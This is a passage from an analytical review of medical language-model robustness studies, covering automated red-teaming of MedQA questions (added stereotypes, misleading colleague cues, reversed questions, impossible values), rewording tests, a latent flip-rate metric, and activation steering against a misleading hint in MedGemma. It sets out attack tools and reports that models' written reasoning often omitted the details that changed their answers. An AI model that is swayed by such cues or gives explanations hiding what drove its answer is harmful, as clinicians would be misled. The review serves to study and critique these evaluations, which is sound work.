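| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 33.0% | 49% |
| Medllama3-v20 | 59.0% | 42.7% | 28.8% | 51% |
| Meditron-70B | 47.7% | 29.5% | 13.4% | 72% |

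Microsoft Research describes GPT-4 and Claude as still comparable to human test-takers, who average 76.6%. This description is generous, since both models ended more than 10 points below that average, although the humans answered the unaltered questions. All seven models are now several generations old, and the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

Part of the decline probably comes from random variation in the target models' answers rather than from the added details. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so their answers could change between runs, and the attacker targeted only correct answers, so accuracy could only fall. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly has about a 19% chance of getting it wrong at least once in four attempts, even if the question is unedited. The accuracy figures include no control in which the models repeatedly answered the original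 questions.

Ness and colleagues did have a test for individual attacks. GPT-4 wrote 30 control versions of the added text, with the same length and sentence structure but different content. Where the attack made the parents immigrants from a region where haemoglobin C is common, for instance, a control made them researchers in a region where malaria is common. For each version, they estimated the probability that the target would choose the correct answer and calculated

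shift = | probability with the added text − probability with the original question |

The p-value is the share of controls with a shift at least as large as the attack's. If it is small, the content of the added text mattered, not just its length.

GPT-4 ranked the successful attacks on GPT-3.5, and the physicians on the team chose four of the top ten to test. In the most convincing one, a six-year-old boy has anaemia, jaundice and bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells. GPT-3.5 correctly diagnosed sickle cell disease. The attacker then added family poverty, frequent hospital visits, a belief in herbal remedies, and a sibling with alpha-thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to haemoglobin C. None of the 30 controls shifted the probability as much, so the p-value was below 1/30 (about 0.033).

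None of the other three cases had a p-value below 0.1. A standard correction for four tests would require a value below 0.0125, which 30 controls are too few to demonstrate. The only evidence that the stereotypes themselves caused the damage is therefore one suggestive case.

Even in that case, the attacker did not follow its instructions. The curved cells still point to sickle cell disease, so the keyed answer is still correct, but ancestry and a sibling's blood disorder are medical evidence, not stereotypes. Ness and colleagues acknowledge that these details make the wrong options more likely. The physicians reviewed only ten successful attacks, so the share of all successful attacks that left the correct answer unchanged is unknown.

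When an attack on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 succeeded, the model's written reasoning left out at least one of the added details in most cases and mentioned none of them in 10 to 20% of cases. A doctor who read the explanation to find out what changed the model's answer could easily miss the cause.

### Combining changes until one works

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave their automated attacker a larger set of tools. Their system, DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic red-teaming, where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), produced the 76% failure rate on open-ended health cases in the previous section. *Beyond Benchmarks*, their preprint of the paper that Nature Health published in July 2026, also describes a test on MedQA. The headline result is that 94% of previously correct answers failed.

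DAS covers 15 models, and this part of it adds a sixteenth, o3-mini. For each model, Pan and colleagues took 100 questions that it had answered correctly. The attacker, OpenAI's o3, could then:

- replace the correct option with "None of the options are correct"
- reverse the question, so that the model has to name every treatment that is not the best one
- add plausible wrong options, for a total of eight or nine
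- insert an irrelevant story, such as a relative's illness
- insert misleading cues, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer
- change a measurement to an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48°C

In each round, the attacker altered the original question and read the model's answer. It tried a different alteration if the answer was correct and stopped if it was wrong. In the fourth and fifth rounds, it could combine more tools. The 94% figure is the median model's share of 100 questions on which at least one of up to five altered versions produced a wrong answer. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

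This kind of rate rises quickly with the number of tries. If each altered version had an independent 43% chance of producing an error, 94% of the questions would fail within five rounds. The tries are not really independent, though. Failures cluster in questions the model is shaky on, as they did for Xian and colleagues, which slows the rise, but the attacker also learns from each answer, which speeds it up. Either way, 94% is a poor guide to how often a single random change would cause an error.

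A single fixed change gives much lower rates, though the drops in accuracy are still large. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes an experiment that made only the first change on the list, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by around 9 to 16% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, by over 25% for GPT-4o and by nearly 40% for Llama 3.3-70B.

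Three of the six tools deliberately change the correct answer (the "none" option, the reversed question and the impossible value), and DAS marks the model against the new answer. When the patient's temperature is changed to 48°C, for example, the altered question includes an option for impossible information and an instruction to choose it, so a model that keeps its original diagnosis has failed. That is a real error, and a typing mistake could plausibly produce such a value, but the model kept an answer it should have changed, which is the opposite of a flip. The 94% is therefore not a flip rate as the first section uses the term.

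The reversed question was the most effective single tool, with an average failure rate of 60%. It is also harder than the original question, because the model must identify every wrong option and DAS gives no credit for an incomplete list. A model that judges each of four wrong options correctly 90% of the time, independently, will get the complete list right only 66% of the time. Pan and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign of memorisation, but some may reflect this added difficulty. They rate the tool as clinically implausible and defend it as a test of reasoning.

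Every altered question also included an instruction that more than one option could be correct. This instruction alone lowered the median accuracy from 86% to 80%, and accuracy fell by more than 35% for each of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3. It may therefore be enough to explain many of those three models' failures on the altered questions.

Two physicians checked 100 altered questions for each of the riskier tools. They judged 96% of the reversed questions valid, 97% of those with impossible values and 86% of those with extra options. The faulty questions still matter, because a search that stops at the first error tends to end on them. They distort the results most for the best models. Suppose that 10% of altered questions are faulty and that models are always marked wrong on those. Faulty questions then account for 22% of the errors of a model that also fails 40% of the valid questions,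 and 53% of the errors of a model that fails only 10%.

The 76% result on open-ended cases is stronger evidence of fragility than the better-known 94%, because it avoids some of these problems. The attacker made only one altered version of each case, so repeated attempts cannot explain the result, and did not use the tools made for multiple-choice questions. The physicians judged 92 to 97% of the edits valid. However, a correct answer can still become wrong under attack only because the model writes a new one.

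### The fairness tests in DAS

According to the abstracts of both versions of the paper, cognitive-bias priming altered recommendations in 81% of fairness tests. This figure does not measure how often models treat patient groups differently, though it is easy to read it that way. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an article from MCML, a research centre to which several of the researchers belong, encourages this misreading by saying that "simply tweaking" a patient's background or tone of voice altered the advice.

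The tests use 415 short multiple-choice cases about matters such as triage and treatment. Each model first answered the original case five times, and its most common answer became the reference. The attacker then saw this answer and tried to change it in four separate ways. On average across the models, the answer changed in

- 81.1% of cases after one added sentence that argued for a different decision, for example by citing a senior doctor's opinion or a recent bad experience
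- 24.1% after a change in the patient's emotional tone
- 24.0% after a change in the patient's identity, such as "black patient" or "very low income patient"
- 23.9% after a change in dialect, language or politeness

The 81% therefore measures how easily a sentence of misleading advice sways a model. The 24% figure for identity also comes from a search, in which o3 chose whichever of 16 labels seemed most likely to change the answer. Physicians had also selected many of the cases for their potential to expose unequal treatment, and the cases deliberately contained little clinical detail.

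It is striking that three such different edits changed almost exactly the same share of answers. One possible explanation is that roughly a quarter of the cases were so finely balanced that any well-chosen edit could tip them. A neutral label, such as "left-handed patient", would have tested this, but DAS didn't include one. Nor do the averages show which labels changed answers most often, so they do not yield a robustness gap between groups. (Other researchers search over demographic descriptions more systematically.)

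These cases have no official correct answer, so DAS counts any change as bias, but some changes could be reasonable. A senior doctor's recommendation in a referral letter is evidence, though weak, and a patient without a home may need a different treatment plan because they have nowhere to store medicine or recover from surgery. The 24% change rate is therefore not an error rate, but it is a good reason to look at the individual cases.

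### Rewording that keeps the meaning

All of these attacks add or replace something. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) instead studied the effect of rewording questions without changing their meaning. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA in ten ways each, such as spelling out abbreviations, putting clinical terms into everyday language, reordering sentences or rephrasing the final question. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

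Alkaeed and colleagues put much more effort into checking the meaning than the other groups did. They used three models that test whether one text follows from another, rather than relying on embeddings, which can be very similar for "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain". A rewording passed if at least two of the three models classified the original and the new version as implying each other. This left 1,776 of the 2,000 rewordings. Two language models and one clinician then reviewed these, and the clinician's final decisions removed 15 more. The correct answer almost certainly stayed the same in the remaining 1,761, although a second clinician would have made the check stronger. The filter may also have discarded legitimate but unusual rewordings, which would make the results look a little too good.

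Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 openly available models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They read each model's answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters. Each model therefore always gave the same answer to an identical question, so run-to-run variation cannot explain any of the changes in its answers.

On average, a rewording changed 7% to 17% of a model's answers, depending on the model and the question set. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording switched the answer between right and wrong. On DiagnosisQA, for example, an average rewording changed 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but 20% of the questions had at least one rewording that changed whether its answer was right. The second rate is higher because a question counts as unstable if any one of about nine rewordings has this effect, not because anyone searched for damaging rewordings.

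The lowest figure in that range, 15%, is misleading. It comes from testing Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has an accuracy of 29%, on MedQA. A model that is usually wrong has few correct answers that can become wrong, and a change from one wrong answer to another is not counted.

Rephrasing the final question was among the most disruptive changes, as was translating clinical terms into everyday language, particularly on MedQA. Abbreviations and passive sentences had less effect. Medical training made no consistent difference, since most comparisons between a medical model and its general-purpose counterpart were not statistically significant. The main results come from models compressed to save memory, and compression affected how often some models changed their answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed 7% of its answers on DiagnosisQA when compressed and 3% at full precision. A hospital that runs a compressed model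 would need to test that version rather than the original.

These rates are far below 94%, but the two experiments don't contradict each other. Alkaeed and colleagues measured how often an ordinary change of wording alters an answer, while DAS measured how often a determined attacker can eventually cause an error, partly by making the question harder. The models also differ, so the gap doesn't show how much of the 94% comes from the search.

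UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 questions, some of which concern misspelt patient records and everyday phrasing. Researchers, including one at the University of Virginia, tested 16 models on it. The models scored lower on safety than on medical knowledge, and instructions to behave safely brought only limited and inconsistent improvements, unlike the warnings about invented tests. The article does not name the models or report a separate robustness score or flip rate. The newest model in DAS dates from June 2025, and Alkaeed and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, so neither experiment shows how often rewording changes the answers of the strongest current models.

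## Tracking edited clinical notes across a diagnostic boundary

An edit can move a case most of the way to the decision boundary without changing the model's answer, so an experiment that records only answers will miss the movement. *Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025) tries to measure it. The method represents each clinical note as a point, edits the note, and checks whether the point has crossed from one diagnosis to another. Vijayaraj criticizes earlier tests such as MedFuzz for measuring only the output. The idea is reasonable and the metric is clearly defined, but the published numbers do not follow the definition.

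### Turning a note into a point

The patients come from *DDXPlus* (2022), a dataset of roughly 1.3 million computer-generated patients, each with an age, sex, symptoms, medical history and diagnosis. Language models rewrote some of these records as clinical notes. Vijayaraj used seven diagnoses: pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, atrial fibrillation, tuberculosis, asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and gastro-oesophageal reflux disease (GERD). The paper mentions 100 notes per diagnosis, but its count of edited samples and its analysis settings both imply 100 in total, or about 14 per diagnosis.

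A program found the medical terms in each note and made one of four edits:

- masking, which replaces a term with a placeholder token
- negation, which turns "has chest pain" into "no chest pain"
- synonym replacement, such as "myocardial infarction" for "heart attack"
- numerical change, which shifts vital signs and laboratory values by 5 to 15%

Vijayaraj applied each edit at five strengths, from 0% to 100% of the terms. Vijayaraj calls the edits adversarial but did not search for the most damaging ones or aim for a particular wrong diagnosis, so the results cannot show whether an attacker could change a note's predicted diagnosis from, say, pulmonary embolism to asthma.

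The next step converts the note into an embedding. For the synthetic notes, Vijayaraj used ClinicalBERT, an encoder, which computes representations of text but does not write answers. It produces 768 numbers for each token, and averaging these over all the tokens gives the note's embedding, which also has 768 numbers. The encoder is frozen (its weights stay fixed), so identical notes always get the same embedding.

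Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the unedited notes differ most. Vijayaraj kept enough directions to cover 90% of the variation, usually 30 to 40, and represented each note with one number per direction. A logistic regression classifier, trained on the unedited notes and their true diagnoses, computes a score for each diagnosis as a weighted sum of those numbers and picks the diagnosis with the highest score. These scores define the decision boundaries.

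The Latent Diagnosis Flip Rate (LDFR) at edit strength t is

LDFR(t) = (1/N) × Σ I[d₀ ≠ dₜ]

where N is the number of notes, d₀ is the classifier's diagnosis for an unedited note, dₜ is its diagnosis for the edited version, and I is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match.

This example applies the formula to one note, using invented numbers and only two directions, a and b. The unedited note is at (1.0, 0.5). Its score for GERD is 2a − b = 1.5 and its score for atrial fibrillation is 2b − a + 0.5 = 0.5, so d₀ is GERD. Masking a quarter of the terms moves the note to (0.6, 0.9), where the scores are 0.3 and 1.7. The predicted diagnosis changes to atrial fibrillation, so the note adds 1 to the sum. Replacing terms with synonyms instead moves the original note the same distance (about 0.57 units) in the opposite direction, to (1.4, 0.1). The scores there are 2.7 and −0.7, so the prediction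 stays GERD and the note adds 0. If masking changes the predicted diagnosis for 20 of 100 notes, the LDFR is 0.20.

### Results on synthetic and real notes

Vijayaraj tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and MedGemma 27B, all small or old by late-2026 standards. Vijayaraj then ran the same procedure on 90 real discharge summaries from DiReCT, a benchmark based on MIMIC-IV. These summaries average 870 tokens, which is too long for ClinicalBERT, so Clinical-Longformer was the encoder instead. The table gives the values that the paper labels LDFR.

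| Edit | Synthetic, unedited | Synthetic, 25% | Synthetic, 100% | Real, unedited | Real, 25% | Real, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Negation | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Numbers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On synthetic notes, masking had by far the largest effect and numerical changes had almost none. On real notes, negation lowered the value more than masking did at 25%, 50% and 75%, and the two ended equal. The published values therefore don't support Vijayaraj's statement that masking also caused the largest decline on real notes.

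The models' own diagnoses followed a similar pattern on the synthetic notes. Accuracy fell most steeply under masking, moderately under negation, and hardly at all when the numbers changed. BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity, stayed above 0.89 at 25% masking, as expected with most of the words still there, even though accuracy had dropped a lot. This is a good reason not to use text similarity as a safety check.

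Vijayaraj also measured how far each edit moved the notes on average. Stronger masking and negation moved them steadily farther, but distance was only weakly related to whether the diagnosis changed. Direction also matters, as the invented note's two moves of equal length show.

### A flip rate of 0.91 with no edits

The first column of the table gives a value of 0.91 for unedited notes, which cannot be a flip rate. With no edit, the encoder and the classifier receive the same note twice, so d₀ and dₜ are identical and the LDFR must be 0. The value also can't be the share of notes that did not flip, because that would be 1.

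Interpreting LDFR as agreement between the classifier and the language model fits much better. Vijayaraj's conclusion describes the fall from 91.3% to 55% as a sign that the classifier "no longer follows the LLM's diagnosis reliably", and a description of the results table calls the column average agreement with the model. But elsewhere the paper treats a high value as a sign of fragility. It calls Llama and Mistral more fragile because their values exceed 0.5 in some cases, and it reports that LDFR "increases" under masking, although the values in the table fall.

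Agreement and flips can vary independently. Suppose the classifier changes its diagnosis of the invented note from GERD to atrial fibrillation. If the language model still answers GERD, the two no longer agree. If the model also switches to atrial fibrillation, they still agree, but both diagnoses have flipped and the patient may get the wrong treatment. A model that switched diagnoses to match the classifier on every note would get the maximum agreement score of 1.

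The published values still give a minimum for how often diagnoses changed. If the classifier and the language model agreed before an edit and disagreed after it, at least one of them must have changed its diagnosis. Full masking lowered agreement by 56 percentage points, so at least one of the two changed in at least 56% of cases. The corresponding minimum is 21% for full negation and 18% for full synonym replacement. These figures don't show which one changed. Vijayaraj defines a flip rate for the language model's own answers that would have shown this, but doesn't tabulate its values.

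The paper claims that crossing the boundary predicts real changes in the models' diagnoses. It supports this with correlations between the classifier's diagnoses and the model's, which show only whether the two tend to match. A test of the claim would compare how often the model changes its diagnosis for notes that crossed the boundary and for notes that did not.

Some of the lost agreement may have nothing to do with the edits. The classifier scored 0.91 on the same unedited notes it was trained on, and classifiers usually do worse on new examples, so agreement would probably have dropped on new unedited notes too. This risk is greater for the real notes, where Vijayaraj needed about 45 directions to describe only 90 notes. With that many directions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate 90 points for more than half of the possible ways of dividing them into two groups. The paper mentions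 cross-validation, which tests a classifier on notes held out from its training, but reports no accuracy from it in the results section.

Even so, the model and the classifier disagreed on about three in ten unedited real notes, so any boundary the classifier found there was a poor approximation of the model's own.

### Whose representation moved

ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer are separate encoders, not the models under test. The shifts the paper describes in "GPT-4O-mini's latent space" are shifts in how ClinicalBERT represents notes in the GPT-4o-mini condition. Using a separate encoder is understandable for the GPT models, because OpenAI does not release their internal representations, but Llama, Mistral and MedGemma are openly available, and researchers can read their activations directly. Vijayaraj acknowledges that a fixed encoder may not match the models' own representations.

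Under masking, a single dimension held up to 20 to 30% of the variance, and it was dimension 752 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama. This must be one of ClinicalBERT's 768 original dimensions, because the principal component analysis kept far fewer than 752 directions. GPT-3.5 and Llama share no internal dimensions, but ClinicalBERT encoded both sets of notes. The concentration therefore looks like a property of ClinicalBERT, or of how it handles masked text, and provides little evidence about either language model.

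The placeholder token is a likely cause. Encoders such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words, so this token appears constantly in their training text but almost never in real text. In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) ran about 5 million tokens through RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once with none. The masked text used more dimensions, especially in the later layers, and they concluded that the encoder reserves some dimensions for the placeholder alone.

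Vijayaraj averaged the final layer, where this effect should be strong. A heavily masked note could therefore move because it contains many placeholders, regardless of which words they replaced. The principal component analysis may remove some of this movement, because it keeps only directions in which unedited notes vary. But the procedure first rescales every dimension to the same variance, which could magnify a shift in a dimension in which real words vary little. Masking an equal number of medically irrelevant words, or deleting the symptoms outright, would have separated the effect of the placeholder from that of the missing information.

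Negation raises the opposite concern, that the embedding barely changes. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this weakness to encoders learning to represent words by their surrounding context, which is nearly the same for a sentence and its negation. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three encoders gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" similarity scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

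These scores may make encoders look worse than they are. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that negating a sentence usually adds one word, while restating it replaces many, so a naive comparison confuses the change in meaning with the number of changed words. In such a comparison, reversing a statement moved its embedding less than rephrasing it in all 180 cases. In the comparison that controlled for this, reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 cases. So encoders do respond to negation, though perhaps not strongly enough to move a note of several hundred words across a boundary. If the language model detected a negated symptom and ClinicalBERT did not, agreement would fall because the language model had interpreted the note correctly.

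ClinicalBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, but the synthetic notes averaged 533 tokens from GPT-4o-mini and 555 from Llama. If ClinicalBERT cut off the ends of the longer notes, edits there could have changed the language model's answer without changing the note's embedding.

### Edits that should change the diagnosis

Vijayaraj illustrates the method with a constructed case. A 55-year-old man has chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and ST elevation on his electrocardiogram. The model diagnoses GERD, then changes its diagnosis to atrial fibrillation when the chest pain is masked. Chest pain with ST elevation is a classic sign of a heart attack, so both answers are wrong, which is more worrying than the change between them. Acting on the first would mean sending a man with a possible heart attack home with antacids.

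A changed diagnosis after masking or negation may be correct. Vijayaraj states that the edits are not meant to preserve meaning, and lists the lack of expert review of the edited notes as a limitation. Two clinicians rated five of the synthetic notes, but only the unedited versions.

Keeping the same diagnosis after an edit can also be a failure. After the program negated every term it found in the synthetic notes, the classifier and the model still agreed on 71% of them. In many of these cases, both were presumably still giving the original diagnosis to a patient who now denied most of the symptoms. An accuracy score based on the original diagnosis would count those answers as correct.

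The model failed differently on a fully masked GERD note in the paper's appendix. It filled the gaps by inventing hypertension, diabetes and a diuretic, and it described the patient as underweight, although she was significantly overweight in the original note. Its final reasoning still supported GERD, but this is weak evidence of stability because one of the prompts already contained the diagnosis and an instruction to explain the evidence for it. The masked note also still showed that her symptoms got worse after eating and better when she sat up, which are useful clues.

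*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) uses a better design. It removes one symptom at a time and requires the diagnosis to stay the same only when that symptom is secondary. Under this rule, a changed diagnosis in Vijayaraj's notes would be an error if the program had masked a mild headache, but not if it had masked the burning sensation that defines reflux.

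A model should also be able to answer that it no longer has enough information. When a note's key findings are masked, "unsure" would often be the best answer, but it would count as a failure in an ordinary flip rate. The seven-way classifier has no "unsure" option, so it would assign a diagnosis even to a blank note. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, sorts changed diagnoses by whether they went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or to "unsure", and none of GPT-5.4's changes were to "unsure".

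Synonym replacement is the only one of the four edits that should never change the diagnosis, so the minimum of 18% is the most interesting of the three figures. Rewording changed a similar share of answers in the experiment by Alkaeed and colleagues, but they checked that each rewording kept the original meaning. Vijayaraj describes no such check, and the 18% applies to the classifier and the model together.

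### Robust to changed numbers, or inattentive to them

Vijayaraj takes the stability under numerical changes as a sign that models underuse quantitative information. For the synthetic notes, a simpler explanation is that they contain very few numbers. If a note has no numbers to change, the test can't show whether a model is robust. The description of patients in *DDXPlus* lists no laboratory values, and the sample GERD note records the vital signs as "Not provided in the data". The note's only numbers are the patient's age and a remark about travel in the last four weeks. The clinicians also complained about missing vital signs.

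Even when a note contains the value, editing it would barely change the encoder's output. Changing a heart rate from 88 to 95 alters one or two tokens in a note of about 400, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes the difference.

The real notes are a better test, and the value stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 on them. But, as with sodium and creatinine, the same relative shift can be trivial for one measurement and serious for another. A heart rate of 80 becomes at most 92, while a rise of only 5% turns a temperature of 37.0°C into a fever of 38.9°C. The published figures pool changes that a robust model should ignore, like the one in heart rate, with changes it should not ignore, like the fever.

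*DeVisE* separates the two possibilities more successfully because it checks whether changing a single vital sign moves the prediction in the medically expected direction. Many of its changes are drastic, such as a heart rate above 110. In full admission notes from MIMIC-IV, the changes flipped predictions of in-hospital death only 4.4% of the time, averaged over eight models, compared with 21.9% in stripped-down notes that contained little besides demographics and vital signs. The predicted risk moved in the right direction 67% of the time in full notes and 88% in stripped-down ones; guessing would give about 50%.

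So the models do use vital signs, but changing the numbers in a full note seldom changes the answer. *DeVisE* suggests that the surrounding text reduces their influence. Some reduction is appropriate, since a doctor with a full history also relies less on any single reading. It is harder to justify that predictions move in the correct direction less often, because a longer note should not make a dangerous heart rate lower a patient's predicted risk.

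*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* points to one possible cause. Most of the 17 models tested could find a requested value in a patient's record more than 85% of the time, but many did much worse when they had to compare values. MedGemma 4B, a smaller relative of the model that Vijayaraj tested, found the right value in 91% of questions about realistic, note-style records but answered under 2% of the comparison questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 99% and 72%. The comparison questions are harder than noticing one abnormal reading, since some require finding the first time a measurement crossed a threshold in a record with up to 50 entries. But a model that can copy out a temperature of 38.9°C without reliably recognizing that it is above a threshold would look stable when someone changes the reading from 37.0°C to 38.9°C.

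## Measurements inside medical models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can record the activations of the model that gives the answer, so they do not need a separate encoder like Vijayaraj's. These recordings show which internal changes accompany an error. Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs to test whether doing so can produce or prevent an error.

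### Sparse autoencoders and activation steering

Each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a concept such as "chest pain" may be spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state h of each token as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), which applies the method to clinical notes, trains the autoencoder to minimise

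sum over all tokens of (squared distance between h and its reconstruction) + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first part of the formula makes the features preserve the information in h, and the second keeps most of them at zero. For example, *PSF-Med* (2026), an experiment on models that answer questions about medical images, used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. Only about 77 were active for a given token, but they explained 99.46% of the variance.

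People or language models then name each feature from the text on which it is most active. These names can mislead. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, ran hospital discharge summaries through Google's Gemma 2 and found that a feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements. Another, labeled as being about highway development, was active on words such as "bypass". O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue for training autoencoders on medical text alone, because general-purpose ones use up their limited features on common patterns, and their features often fragment or absorb one another.

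A feature that is active when the model errs is correlated with the error but may not cause it. *PSF-Med* chose layer 17 of MedGemma 4B because its activations best predicted which answers would flip after a paraphrase, but this doesn't show that anything in layer 17 causes the flips.

Activation steering tests for a cause by changing the hidden state directly:

new h = h − α × Δ

Here Δ is the direction to remove and α sets the strength of the removal. In the two-number example from the first section, the model answers "urgent" if 4a + b is greater than 10. Suppose a misleading hint moves a note from (2, 3) to (1.5, 3.4). The score falls from 11 to 9.4, and the answer changes to "not urgent". Subtracting the hint's shift, Δ = (−0.5, 0.4), restores the correct answer. But suppose the software also subtracts Δ from a note without a hint at (1.8, 2.4), which scores 9.6 and is correctly "not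 urgent". The score rises to 11.2, and the answer becomes wrong.

If steering changes the output, the representation at that layer can influence the answer. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction, because a strong push can produce activations that no real note would. Pushing equally hard in a random direction helps check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. If removing a feature changes nothing, the feature may be irrelevant, or other features may carry the same information.

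### A misleading hint in MedGemma

*Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026) used these methods to study why false suggestions change the answers of MedGemma-27B, Google's open medical model. The researchers asked it 1,273 MedQA questions twice, once unaltered and once with a sentence saying that most colleagues believed a particular wrong option was correct. In 135 cases (10.6%), the model switched from the right answer to the suggested one.

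A flip counted only if the model chose the hinted option, so this is a targeted attack as defined in the first section. The 10.6% success rate is much lower than the 81% for misleading advice in DAS, but DAS tailored a sentence to each case and counted any change of answer. The 10.6% also slightly understates the model's susceptibility, because the 1,273 questions include some that it got wrong without a hint.

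For each flipped question, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz subtracted the hidden state without the hint from the hidden state with it at all 62 layers, then averaged the differences across questions to get one direction per layer. The direction settled around layer 26, in the middle of the network, and stayed very similar through layer 35.

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz then used sparse autoencoders to look for a few features responsible for the bias. Several stood out at layers 27 and 28, but removing or suppressing them corrected none of the flipped answers. Only about 50 of the 100 most affected features at layer 26 were also among the 100 most affected at layer 27, so the two sets shared 33% of their combined features. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz concluded that when some features are suppressed, the model carries the bias through others.

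That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The suppressed features may have carried too little of the shift to matter. Demonstrating rerouting would require showing that other features become more active after the suppression. The overlap is also hard to interpret because the paper alternates between "features" and "dimensions". If these are autoencoder features, each layer's list is trained separately, so feature 500 at layer 26 may be unrelated to feature 500 at layer 27.

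### What steering corrected and what it cost

Steering along the whole direction worked better. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz subtracted twice the average shift at one layer at a time. This did almost nothing before layer 20 and worked best at layer 29. Stronger steering with the same vector ruined the model's answers in general.

They then sorted the individual shifts into two clusters and gave each cluster its own vector. This corrected more answers, at a much higher price:

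| Method at layer 29 | Answers corrected when the hint was present | Correct answers kept when there was no hint |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for all questions | 21.9% | 91.2% |
| One vector per cluster | 29.2% | 73.0% |

None of these percentages is possible with 135 cases, but all four fit 137. The shared total suggests that the retention figures come from the same questions that the hint had flipped. With 137 cases, the single vector would have corrected 30 answers, kept 125 correct answers and spoiled 12, while the cluster vectors would have corrected 40, kept 100 and spoiled 37.

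This is a bad trade-off for a hospital unless it steers the model only when it detects a hint, because most questions presumably don't contain one. The loss on ordinary questions could be smaller than 9% or 27%, though, because the model was probably already less sure of the answers that changed under a hint. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz call this a loss of medical knowledge and consider it a critical barrier to clinical use. However, they measured only whether the model still picked the right letter, and they do not report which topics suffered.

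The reported gains may also be too high, because the researchers tested the vectors on the same flipped questions they used to create them. The main text describes no separate test set. It also does not explain how the software assigns a new question to a cluster. The clusters consist of differences between the hinted and unhinted versions of a question, but a real user would type only one version.

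Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz think the two clusters reflect complex and simple questions. Their evidence is that sentences averaged 13.8 words in one cluster and 13.0 in the other (p = 0.024). The other two properties they compared, text length and reading level, did not differ significantly. The difference in sentence length would not be significant either after a standard correction for three tests, which requires a p-value below 0.017.

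The paper also describes layer 29 as the causal bottleneck where the bias forms, but the experiment shows only that subtraction works best there. A hint could bias the model over several layers and still be easiest to cancel at one of them. The main text reports no test with a random direction of equal size, so an arbitrary disturbance might also have changed some of the 30 corrected answers.

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz acknowledge that they did not compare against an instruction to ignore suggestions from colleagues, which would be the most useful comparison to add. The instruction would take almost no effort to implement and would not directly alter the model's activations. However, either remedy could make the model disregard a colleague who is right.

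### Unstable cancer staging

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026), in *Why Large Language Models' Clinical Reasoning Fails*, combined a larger set of input changes with sparse autoencoders. They made 355 systematic changes to physician-validated cancer cases and tested GPT-5, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B on the results. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted accuracy on staging (judging how far a cancer has spread) by over 50%. Models also gave a definite stage when the case did not contain enough information for one.

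Modi and colleagues trained autoencoders on a billion tokens from 50,000 MIMIC-IV notes to examine the models' internal representations. (That averages 20,000 tokens per note, far more than a typical discharge summary contains, so the training presumably reused the same notes.) In MedGemma, the strongly active features mostly identified the word itself, while the weakly active ones carried its meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread the information evenly.

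When researchers edit MedGemma's activations, a cleaning step that discards weak features as noise might discard the part that separates "cardiac arrest" from "respiratory arrest". Modi and colleagues found that the two models also responded differently when given retrieved reference material, and they warn that a remedy for one model could harm another. But with only two architectures, differences in encoding and behaviour can easily coincide by chance. The 355 changes show that the answers are unstable, but showing that the encoding explains the instability would require an experiment that alters only the encoding.

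### False trial evidence and the toaster

In the invented-test experiments, one false term was enough to mislead a model. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, instead gave models whole trial reports about absurd or dangerous treatments. They took 203 questions comparing a treatment with an alternative, along with the trial reports needed to answer them, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. For example, a question about a blood-pressure drug could become one about mustard gas, with trial reports describing its benefits.

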